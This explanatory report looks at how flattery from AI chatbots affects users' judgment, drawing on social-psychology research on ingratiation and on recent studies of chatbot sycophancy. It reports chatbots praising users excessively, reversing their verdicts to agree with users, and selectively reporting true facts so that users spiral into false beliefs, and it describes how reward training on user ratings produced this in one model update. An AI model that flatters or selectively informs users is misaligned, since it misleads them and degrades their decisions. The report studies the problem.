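# Flattery from AI systems: whether its influence lasts and whether it survives being recognized

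## Flattery, ingratiation and sycophancy: the terms and the question

Flattery is praise given without regard to whether the listener has earned it, or beyond what the listener has earned. People tend to like those who flatter them. Social psychologists have studied this since the early 1960s, and some of their experiments suggest that flattery still has some effect on people who recognize it. Chatbots also praise their users and agree with them more than the facts warrant. Researchers have begun to test how this affects users' judgment, how long the effect lasts and whether it stops once users know about it. They use older terms, which different authors use in different ways.

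### Ingratiation and its tactics

The psychologist Edward Jones established the field's terms in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983) quotes his definition of ingratiation as "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about how attractive one's own qualities are. In other words, ingratiation is behaviour meant to make another person like you so that you benefit.

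The word "illicitly" narrows the definition, because nearly everyone wants to be liked and Jones recognized that counting every attempt to become more attractive would be far too broad. Tulips (1977) explains in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* that Jones reserved the term for behaviour that goes beyond what people normally expect of each other. One way to make this precise is to treat conversation as an exchange in which each person's rewards should be proportional to their contribution. Ingratiators exaggerate their contribution to get a bigger reward. Tulips gives the examples of a student who tells a tutor that he wrote his essay under heavy pressure from other courses and a social climber who invents an aristocratic ancestor.

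So the same act can be ingratiation or not, depending on the motive. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you want to borrow the friend's car later but not if you are just being helpful. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it. An ulterior motive is a reason, visible to the target and other than truth, for the flatterer to say something pleasant, such as a pay review next week. A target who spots one may discount the compliment, or give it less weight because of what they believe about its source. Jones thought flatterers could even end up worse off than before if the target saw through them.

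Tulips and Hamilton both list three tactics from Jones's book: praising the other person, agreeing with them, and presenting oneself attractively. *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings* (Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton, 2004) draws on the book and on later work by Jones and Wortman, and adds a fourth tactic, doing favours. Most researchers now use this list of four.

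- *Praise* includes compliments and also a show of interest in the target's personal life.
- *Agreement* runs from a simple "you're right" to restating the target's position as though it were one's own.
- *Favours* are tasks that nobody required. They leave the target with a debt, because people feel they should return what they receive.
- *Self-presentation* usually means advertising one's strengths, though modesty can work as well: by disclaiming a quality, the speaker can imply that the target has it.

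Research on chatbots is mostly about praise and agreement.

### What separates flattery from its neighbours

Psychologists usually define flattery between people by its purpose. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), a set of studies of bosses who reward flatterers, defines it as any praise designed to win liking for personal gain, "whether accurate or not". By that definition, a true compliment is flattery if the speaker is after a promotion. This works well for offices but poorly for chatbots, which have no promotion to win, so even their emptiest compliments might not qualify. Defining flattery as praise the listener hasn't earned avoids the need to settle what, if anything, a chatbot wants.

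It does require some way of telling how much praise a person has earned. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer one. Their starting point is that the same words can be fitting for one person and excessive for another: "great job" suits a five-year-old who has just done a sum, and sounds odd addressed to an engineer. They score the quality of what the user contributed (V) and the quality one would expect from that user (E), both between 0 and 1. The praise that the situation warrants (W) rises with the gap V − E, up to a ceiling. They then add up the intensity of all the praise in the chatbot's response (P), and the excess is

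excess praise = max(0, P − W).

A correct sum gets V = 1 whoever does it. For the child, E is low, so the gap between V and E is wide and a lot of praise is warranted, while for the engineer the gap is close to zero. The full measure makes this calculation separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then combines the three.

The formula's weights are based on human judgments, which vary. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to mark excessive praise without training in the method. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. So people can recognize excessive praise, but they disagree about a fair number of cases.

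Politeness, warmth and agreement are easier to distinguish from flattery. Politeness often means leaving something out, such as not mentioning a colleague's bad haircut, while a flatterer would praise it. Warmth acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anyone, so "I understand why you feel that way" is warm but, unlike "that is a brilliant insight", isn't praise. Agreement is a position on a question, and a chatbot can agree with a user without praising her, or compliment her question while telling her she is wrong.

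Flattery is one form of sycophancy, which in an AI system means a tendency to agree with, affirm or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define sycophancy similarly, as excessive or uncritical alignment with what the user asserts about facts, judgments or feelings. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which an AI system invents false information, because a sycophantic answer can be entirely true and still lean towards pleasing the user. Experimenters who instruct a chatbot to be sycophantic often get agreement, reassurance and praise all at once, and then can't tell how much of the effect came from the praise.

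### Why chatbots flatter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further with rewards, scoring its answers so that training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of those scores depend on what people like, which can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. According to the usual explanation, given in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), people tend to prefer answers that fit their own preferences, so training on human feedback teaches models to please.

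In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th staff could see a problem, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the model's memory and data, and that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

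OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI did say that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Its trial before the launch is consistent with this. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the users' response.

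Chatbots still flatter users in 2026, though how much depends heavily on the model and the subject. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT‑5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash on their test set. Excessive praise was rare when questions had a definite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of responses on chemistry, compared with 41.9% on moral reasoning. The test set also includes deliberately meaningless statements written to sound wise, so the overall percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter flattery.

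Jiang and colleagues measured agreement instead. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user then expressed a preference opposite to the model's verdict, without arguing for it. The models switched sides in 5% to 56% of cases. Those that switched most often were small, older models that anyone can download, while all eight commercial models without public weights switched in at most 17.5% of cases. Some of the switching may be reasonable, because whether a personal choice is good depends partly on whether the person likes it. Reversals were far more common on education (39%) and relationships (32%) than on health (13%) or the environment (7%).

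### A business plan, and what might change

Suppose a user knows that chatbots flatter. She shows one her plan for a café that also repairs bicycles, and she is counting on forty customers a day. The chatbot replies that the plan is excellent and that she has a rare eye for the market.

The reply could change her view of the chatbot, which may now seem more likeable or more intelligent. It could also make forty customers a day seem more likely, and she might come to think of herself as a more gifted businesswoman than most. This report uses "judgment" for what a user concludes about a question, a decision or themselves, which includes her conclusions about the plan and about herself. It uses "reliance" for how far a user trusts the chatbot, follows it and returns to it. The reply could change her reliance by affecting whether she brings the chatbot her lease to look over and whether she takes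 its advice on that too.

Either of these can happen without the other. She might enjoy the compliment, like the chatbot for it and still cut her estimate to twenty-five customers. Or she might dismiss the chatbot as a flatterer but still become more confident in her estimate of forty. An experiment that measures only how much people like a flattering chatbot therefore does not show that it misleads them.

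Her view of the chatbot may also depend on how a researcher measures it. An explicit attitude is the evaluation she gives when she has time to think. An implicit attitude is a fast, automatic evaluation, which researchers measure by having people give ratings under time pressure or by timing their reactions to words and pictures. According to the theory of dual attitudes, an old automatic evaluation can persist alongside a newer, considered one of the same thing.

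Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group gives a higher rating than one from the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when d is 0.8.

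The comparison condition, meaning what the other group did, matters just as much. In chatbot experiments, that group may use a neutral chatbot, a critical one, an ordinary commercial one or none. If people respond differently to a flattering chatbot and a critical one, the difference could come entirely from the critical one putting them off. An ordinary chatbot already flatters to some degree, so a comparison with it will make the effect of flattery look smaller than it is.

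### How long, and how much the user knows

If the café owner talks to the chatbot every evening for a month and is still overconfident on the last evening, that is an effect under continued exposure. If she stops using the chatbot and still believes in her forty customers three weeks later, that is an effect after exposure ends. Only the second case shows that the influence can persist without more flattery. But an effect that needs daily renewal may do just as much harm to someone who keeps using the chatbot every day.

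Recognition, the user's awareness that she is being flattered, also comes in several degrees. She may notice it herself, perhaps when the chatbot lavishly praises an ordinary detail such as her price for a cappuccino. She may have read a general warning, in a news story or under the chat window, that chatbots tend to flatter. Or somebody may tell her about her own case, for instance by showing her that the same chatbot also called the plan excellent after a friend had scrambled all the figures. In the example she knows only that chatbots tend to flatter, so she can't rule out that her plan really is excellent.

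She will probably have to notice the flattery on her own. Between people, onlookers often catch flattery that its target misses. Hamilton cites a 1967 experiment by Jones and three colleagues in which bystanders were more sensitive to an ingratiator's insincerity than the targets were. Du and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot rarely has any bystanders. Timing also affects what recognition can do. She can be on her guard while she reads the reply if she is warned beforehand, but if she learns about the flattery a week later, she has already formed an opinion of the plan and may have signed the lease.

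## When flattery works and when a visible motive spoils it

Flattery between people usually works, at least in making the target like the flatterer more. The main evidence is *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies. It found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. So a boss who hears compliments from an employee all year will probably warm to the employee, but may rate their work only slightly higher.

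The effect on liking also depends on the tactic. In *Set up for a Fall*, a study of flattered chief executives, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) note that flattery and agreement made people like the ingratiator in Gordon's data, but self-promotion did not. Jones had found the same and concluded that self-promoters aim to look competent instead. Self-promotion can also help. In *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, Peck and Levashina (2017) pooled studies of job interviews and of performance ratings at work, and found that tactics focused on oneself work better in interviews, while tactics focused on the other person, such as praise, work better on the job. This may be because an interviewer mostly wants to know whether a stranger can do the work, while a boss also has to get along with the person for years.

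Jones explained the liking by saying that people find it hard not to like someone who seems to think highly of them. Park and colleagues add that compliments, like favours, can leave the target feeling indebted. People like those who agree with them partly because they like others who resemble them, and partly because agreeing with someone's opinion also endorses their judgment. The rewards can be large. Earlier research by Westphal and Stern found that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were more likely to get that person's recommendation for a seat on another company's board.

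### Targets and onlookers

Gordon found that targets of ingratiation responded differently from people who only watched it. Peck and Levashina found the same gap in job interviews, where ingratiation and self-promotion raised ratings more when the target gave the rating than when an observer did.

*Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (Vonk, 2002) explains why the target of a compliment reads it more generously than an onlooker does. Believing the compliment lets the target think well of herself. An onlooker gains nothing from believing it and is quicker to suspect a selfish motive.

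Park and colleagues draw on persuasion research to describe how people come to read flattery generously. People scrutinize a message less closely when it reflects well on them. They then search their memories for events that support it, and most people can find some. If they have heard similar compliments before, they take the repetition as a sign that the opinion is widely shared, and they overestimate how widely. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. The manager didn't mention to him that industry conditions had also been improving, which could have been the main reason for the recovery. The chief executive could remember both the rough patch and the recovery, so he would easily have found support for the compliment.

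Another explanation is that targets are too busy to be suspicious. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argue that working out a salesperson's motives takes mental effort. A customer has to keep up her side of the conversation while deciding whether to buy, whereas an onlooker can concentrate on why the salesperson is being so nice. If targets are just busy, the gap between them and onlookers should close once they have time to think, but it should remain if they want to believe the compliment.

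The second prediction has some support. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) reports that flattery had less effect on people who had first thought about one of their own good qualities, for instance by writing about it. This makes sense if flattery works by satisfying a wish to feel good about oneself, because these people had already satisfied that wish.

This account seems to imply that people with low self-esteem should be especially easy to flatter. Self-verification theory, by contrast, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, so someone with a low opinion of herself should reject praise. William Swann and three colleagues tested the two ideas in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987) by giving favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with high or low opinions of their own social abilities. Those with low opinions found the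 unfavourable feedback more accurate, as self-verification theory predicts, but the favourable feedback still put them in a better mood. So low self-esteem appears to make people doubt praise without stopping them from enjoying it.

HKUST (2016) describes research in which people who saw a salesperson compliment another customer had conflicting reactions, partly because of envy, even when the sale was already over. An onlooker who thinks badly of a flatterer may therefore be reacting out of envy rather than seeing the flatterer's motive accurately.

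Observers also judge the person who receives the flattery. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, on what people think of a leader who does favours for a flatterer. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively "fallen for flattery". They rated such leaders as less competent, felt less committed to them and saw the organization as less fair. An unfamiliar leader could seem warmer after granting the favour, presumably because it looked generous, but a familiar leader did not.

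According to Rogers and colleagues, observers judge the leader naive because they find the flatterer's motive obvious and assume that any sensible leader would see it and refuse the favour. They infer that a leader who grants it must have missed the motive. But a leader may see the motive and grant the favour anyway, perhaps because refusing is awkward or because the flatterer deserves it. The studies therefore measure the leader's reputation and don't establish whether real leaders are fooled.

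### The flatterer's dilemma

Jones pointed out that the more flatterers need someone to like them, the more suspect their praise becomes. An employee who depends on her boss's goodwill has a strong reason to flatter him, so he has a strong reason to doubt her praise. He would probably believe the same words from a colleague in another department who wants nothing from him. Gordon's results fit this, since the effect of ingratiation varied with how transparent it was.

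People still flatter in these situations. Park and colleagues found that chief executives with high social standing received more flattery and agreement than others, especially when the people around them had lower standing and so had more to gain. These flatterers often succeed by making their motive harder to see. Stern and Westphal found in 2010 that managers and directors often begin by mentioning something they share with the target, such as a religion or a political party, or phrase the compliment as a request for advice. "How did you know that market was about to turn?" sounds like curiosity. Flatterers can also avoid outright lies, and Jones observed that they typically do so by choosing which truths to tell.

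In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model, a general theory of how listeners deal with such tactics. It distinguishes what a listener knows about the topic, the speaker, and persuasion itself. The last of these includes beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how those tactics affect people. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a textbook summary of this research, adds that people judge a tactic by how effective and how appropriate it seems. For example, a shopper could think that compliments from salespeople are unfair but never work on her. Most people also have practice as both persuaders and targets of persuasion.

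A central idea in the model is that a remark changes meaning once the listener recognizes it as a tactic. A shopper who hears "That jacket suits you" as a sales tactic takes it as information about the salesperson instead of the jacket. Friestad and Wright did not assume that listeners would then always resist, because listeners have goals of their own. Someone who wants a pleasant afternoon in town may let the compliment pass.

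Later researchers have questioned whether knowledge of persuasion leads mainly to suspicion. According to Kellogg Insight (2017), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, earlier experimenters had reminded participants that marketers try to manipulate them. Kent Grayson and Mathew Isaac instead encouraged participants to keep an open mind about the marketer's motives, and found that this knowledge could also increase trust. So some of the suspicion in the earlier experiments may have come from those reminders.

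### Experiments that varied the motive

People can like a flatterer even when they know he wants something from them. Drachman, deCarufel and Insko found this in *The Extra Credit Effect in Interpersonal Attraction* (1978), which Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* made widely known. Men in North Carolina received comments about themselves from a person who needed a favour from them. Some men heard only praise, some only criticism and some a mixture. The men liked the person who gave only praise best, even though they understood that he stood to gain from it. They liked him as much when the praise was untrue as when it was true.

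In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) found a much harsher response, but from people judging someone's behaviour towards others. In the first two of five experiments, participants found a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In the third, pleasant behaviour towards superiors made people suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion.

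Vonk's fourth experiment suggests that people can also see this pattern where it does not exist. Participants wrongly perceived a person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others, apparently because they expected people to flatter their superiors. In the fifth experiment, participants recognized the "licking upward-kicking downward" pattern regardless of how much time they had to process the information.

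That last result seems to conflict with Campbell and Kirmani's claim that suspicion takes effort, but their four experiments suggest an explanation. The researchers varied how easily the salesperson's motive came to mind, and compared busy targets with onlookers who had attention to spare. When the motive came to mind easily, both groups used what they knew about persuasion and became suspicious. When it was less obvious, busy targets rated the salesperson as more sincere than onlookers did. On this account, the people in Vonk's experiments needed little time because grovelling to a boss is so familiar.

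Main, Dahl and Darke (2007), in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion*, found that customers distrusted a clerk's compliment even after the sale, when the clerk had no obvious reason to lie. They call this a "sinister attribution error", which means suspecting worse motives than the situation warrants.

*Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes a field experiment with 102 students at a sunglasses kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union. The clerk flattered some customers before they bought and others only afterwards, telling both groups that the sunglasses were great, looked good on them and really suited them. With a control group, the clerk just chatted. After buying, customers rated the clerk's trustworthiness in a questionnaire. Those who had been flattered distrusted the clerk, even when the compliments came after the sale.

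Kelley Main's doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (2004), on which the paper builds, shows more clearly how much the setting matters. Main first gave people written scenarios. Readers responded negatively to flattery before a purchase, which was reasonable, but they also responded more negatively than was warranted to flattery afterwards. Customers in a real shop distinguished even less between the two and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative evaluation before the flattery. This ought to make a compliment more believable, because a clerk who only wanted a sale would be unlikely to start with criticism, but customers responded only slightly more positively.

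Campbell and Kirmani's busy targets gave the salesperson the benefit of the doubt when the motive was not obvious, but customers at the kiosk did not. Shoppers may expect the worst of salespeople. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics and 9% for national politicians. Experience with other sellers may also have made the kiosk customers wary. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) reports another study by Peter Darke, one of the kiosk researchers, in which a deceptive advertisement made people respond more negatively to later advertisements, including other companies', even 24 hours later. If this kind of general distrust explains the kiosk result, customers distrusted the compliment because it came from a salesperson, and its timing hardly mattered.

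Customers also differ in how much they trust salespeople. *Rose-colored glasses* (2012), a news report, describes research by Andrew Wilson and Peter Darke in which people who believe in a basically just world trusted salespeople more than other people did, but only after making a purchase. Averages across all customers can hide differences like this.

The conflict with Drachman and colleagues seems sharper. Their men liked a flatterer who plainly wanted something, whereas the students distrusted a clerk who had nothing left to sell. But liking and trust are different responses, and people can like a salesman without trusting him. The men were also dealing with a person who had evaluated them, while the students met a clerk, whose job people already associate with empty compliments. No single rule about visible motives fits all these results. A motive that comes easily to mind makes people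 doubt the flatterer's sincerity and turns onlookers against him, but it does not reliably stop the target from liking him.

### Doubting, disliking and correcting

Researchers and ordinary people use "discounting" for at least three different things. A customer whose sales clerk says her new sunglasses suit her may doubt that the clerk meant it, dislike the clerk for trying to flatter her, or correct her opinion of the sunglasses to what it would have been if the clerk had said nothing.

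People don't always dislike a flatterer whose praise they doubt. The men in Drachman and colleagues' experiment recognized the evaluator's motive and liked him anyway. People can also dislike a flatterer while believing the praise, as when a colleague thinks the boss gave a good speech but can't stand the person who rushed up to say so.

Correcting for the compliment is a separate task from judging the clerk, because the customer has to adjust her view of her sunglasses. To do that, she needs some idea of what she would have thought without the compliment, which she can't find out directly. Doubting the clerk may not be enough. If the compliment reminded her of times a friend admired her taste, those memories are real and still count in her favour after she decides the clerk was insincere. She can also overcorrect and conclude that the sunglasses must look bad because a clerk praised them.

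The motive experiments mostly measured the other two responses. Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, Vonk how likeable a person seemed, and Main and colleagues how much customers trusted the clerk. These are all ratings of another person, and they do not show how the compliment affected the target's own judgment.

Darren Dahl, one of the kiosk researchers, told Chan that such sales pitches do little to get people to buy. The kiosk experiment is weak evidence for that, because the customers who filled in the questionnaire had already bought their sunglasses. Testing the claim would require counting how many people buy with and without flattery. To find out whether customers correct their judgment, a researcher would also have to ask how good the sunglasses look and compare the ratings from customers who were and weren't complimented. If distrustful customers still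 gave higher ratings, the flattery would have influenced them despite their distrust.

### Flattered chief executives

Park and colleagues measured what flattery's targets think of themselves and what they do afterwards. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with more than $100 million in sales. They received 572 replies and used the 451 from executives who stayed for at least three more years and whose outside directors had answered separate questions. They also surveyed the people most likely to flatter these executives, mainly directors and senior managers at other firms, and 3,135 replied.

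The researchers asked the likely flatterers how often they had exaggerated. On average, respondents said that over the previous 12 months they had slightly exaggerated a compliment on the executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had agreed with the executive's view on strategy without completely sharing it 3.31 times. Executives' own counts of the compliments they had received closely matched these reports.

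To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked each executive to compare his or her strategic judgment and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". They asked the colleagues to rate the executive on the same scale. For each question,

overconfidence = executive's self-rating − colleagues' average rating.

Executives who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident. The correlation was 0.24, so flattery by itself accounts for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence between executives. This link must come mainly from how the executives rated themselves, rather than from colleagues flattering executives they privately considered weak, because flattery was almost unrelated to the colleagues' ratings (a correlation of −0.03).

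When a company was doing worse than its competitors, more overconfident chief executives also changed its strategy less over the following two years. Park and colleagues measured change through shifts in spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads, in debt, and in the range of products the company sold. Companies that changed less then performed worse, and poor performance made dismissal more likely. The researchers combined all the steps from flattery to dismissal and estimated that in a badly performing company, one standard deviation more flattery raised the executive's chance of dismissal by 64%. This is a relative increase, and because it comes from a statistical model with several links, it is much less certain than the correlations.

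Flattered executives heard about problems as often as others did but were less likely to change course. Park et al. asked how often colleagues had passed on negative information about performance, competitors and the industry, and found no relationship with flattery. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that executives keep failing strategies because flatterers hide bad news. Praise in the press also predicted slower change, but not once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues.

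However, the study did not assign flattery at random. A chief executive who already thinks highly of himself may invite more of it, or colleagues may flatter confident people because they expect it to work. The results held when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, among the 313 executives with answers from two consecutive years, for earlier overconfidence. Such controls only help with traits that researchers have measured reasonably well. An experiment that randomly varied the praise would give better evidence that flattery causes overconfidence, but it would be hard to run on the heads of large companies for several years.

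The executives surveyed knew how often colleagues had complimented them, but Park and colleagues also did not report whether the executives recognized the exaggeration. The closest evidence is that, among badly performing companies, flattery was more strongly related to slowness to change when the flatterers used more sophisticated tactics, such as phrasing a compliment as a request for advice. This fits the idea that hiding the motive protects flattery's effect on judgment as well as on liking, but a target may not recognize even a clumsy compliment as flattery.

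Executives who received a lot of flattery one year tended to receive a lot the next year too, so many of them probably continued to hear praise after the survey, during the two years in which they kept their failing strategies. This ongoing praise may be why their overconfidence lasted.

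## How far a perfectly rational listener could correct for flattery

To judge whether someone has given a compliment too much weight, we need to know how much weight it deserved. We can calculate this with probability theory for a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the flatterer's habits. She can protect herself well against empty praise, but protecting herself is harder when the flatterer also chooses which facts she hears.

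### What a compliment is worth

Suppose the café owner thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad, and she knows that the chatbot praises every good plan and 90% of bad ones. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, determines how far the praise should move her:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing praise if the plan is good, divided by the chance of hearing it if the plan is bad. Here it is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Her odds that the plan is good rise from 1 to 1.11, or from a probability of 50% to about 53%, so the compliment should hardly change her mind.

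Now suppose she wrongly believes that the chatbot praises only 30% of bad plans. The ratio becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and she ends up 77% sure that the plan is good, even though her reasoning is as good as before.

Researchers could test how well people discount praise by telling participants about the 90% rate and seeing who ends up near 53%. A participant who ends up at 60% has treated the praise as if the chatbot praised only two-thirds of bad plans. Researchers could also ask participants how often they think the chatbot praises bad plans, because some people may underestimate the rate while others know it but fail to apply it. A warning might help only the first group.

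An owner whose confidence in the plan drops to 40% has overcorrected. This chatbot praises good plans more often than bad ones, so its praise is never evidence against a plan.

Repeated praise makes mistakes about the rate more harmful. If the chatbot would praise the same plan every evening, the second and third compliments add no information. But an owner who believes the 30% rate and counts three evenings of praise as three independent opinions becomes 97% sure that the plan is good.

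Even if she discounts the praise perfectly, she doesn't get the advice she wanted. A chatbot that praised only good plans would have shown her whether hers was good, but this one usually leaves her about as unsure as she was before. She learns for certain that her plan is bad only if the chatbot withholds praise, which it does for one bad plan in ten.

### When the flatterer chooses the facts

Chatbots usually give reasons along with their praise. This one might mention that 300 cyclists pass the site every day and leave out that two cafés on the same street have closed. Even if the owner knows how often it praises bad plans, she can't tell how much weight to give the cyclist count unless she also knows what else the chatbot could have mentioned.

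Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this problem. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
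2. The chatbot sees two data points. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one data point. With probability π it answers sycophantically, which means giving whatever report most supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule.

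The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever a user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, even if the user later recovered.

The first case is a naive user, who assumes every report is honest and randomly chosen. She gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the first one moves her from 50% to 60%. She reaches 99% after hearing 12 more reports for one side than for the other. An honest chatbot very rarely leads her to 99% confidence in the falsehood. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of all users reach that point, because nothing they hear depends on the truth and they become convinced of whichever opinion they happen to voice first. Even at π = 0.1, these spirals are significantly more common than with an honest chatbot.

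Spirals develop because each time the simulated chatbot agrees with the user, she becomes more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues confirmed this by testing a chatbot that invented reports at random rather than to please the user. It also misled some naive users, but at every value of π above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

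Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced spirals among naive users, but spirals still became more common as π rose, because a sycophantic chatbot can choose which true facts to report. In a single round where the user voices the falsehood, an honest chatbot supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can support her whenever at least one of its two data points favours the falsehood, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

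This also affects whether a naive user can recover from a false belief. Once convinced of it, she states it in nearly every round. If π is above about 0.42, she hears more true facts that support the belief than oppose it, so longer conversations tend to strengthen it. If the chatbot invents reports, the threshold is about 0.17.

The simulation probably overstates how well the ban on invented facts would work in practice. Chandra and colleagues used two data points for convenience, but a real chatbot has far more facts to choose from. With ten data points, it would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one true fact that supports the falsehood.

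### Users who know the chatbot may be sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user. She knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it picks its sycophantic answers, but not how often it gives them (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimate of π along with her belief about the claim.

No more than about 1.5% of informed users spiralled at any value of π, compared with up to half of naive users. The figure for informed users comes from the paper's chart of their spiral rates, which only goes up to 0.015, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Informed users still spiralled significantly more often than they did with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and their rate declined from 0.6 upwards.

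The rate stays so low for a mathematical reason. *How likely am I to be misled?* (Pruss, 2012) considers someone who starts at 50% and correctly judges how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The chance that the evidence leaves her giving the truth a probability of p or less is at most p/(1 − p), however cleverly someone has arranged the evidence. For 99% confidence in a falsehood, p is 0.01 and the limit is about 1%. The informed user doesn't know π, so her rate can exceed this limit at particular values of π, but not on average across the values she considers possible. The limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its reports.

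So a rational listener who understands the flatterer can avoid nearly all of these spirals. Chandra and colleagues emphasize the remaining risk, quoting OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about scale, but some of those people would come to believe something false by chance even with an honest chatbot.

Very sycophantic chatbots are easier to detect because their answers depend so heavily on what the user just said. The model's numbers imply the following rates of support for the opinion she has stated:

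| Chatbot | Her opinion is true | Her opinion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 40% |
| Sycophantic in 30% of answers, can invent | 72% | 58% |
| Always sycophantic, can invent | 100% | 100% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 84% | 64% |

Constant agreement soon looks suspicious, since an honest chatbot would support the same opinion ten consecutive times less than 1% of the time. Moderate sycophancy is harder to notice. The chatbot in the second row supports a user's false opinion 58% of the time, almost as often as an honest chatbot would support a true one.

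The last row has the same problem, which may explain why informed users spiralled more often with the chatbot that stuck to true facts than with the one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention. Banning invention helps naive users, but it would then also remove some of the clues that informed users rely on.

The table also suggests that a user could detect the truthful sycophant by arguing both sides. An honest chatbot's two rates add up to 100%, while this one's add up to 148%. But as the simulated user grows more confident, she voices the other opinion less often, so she stops collecting the evidence that would expose the chatbot. The café owner could avoid this by opening a new conversation and presenting the plan as one she expects to fail.

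### Influence on a listener who knows everything

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to "Bayesian persuasion", a theory from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the theory with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

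Out of 100 defendants, this investigation implicates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge considers each of these 60 defendants 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Without an investigation, she would convict nobody.

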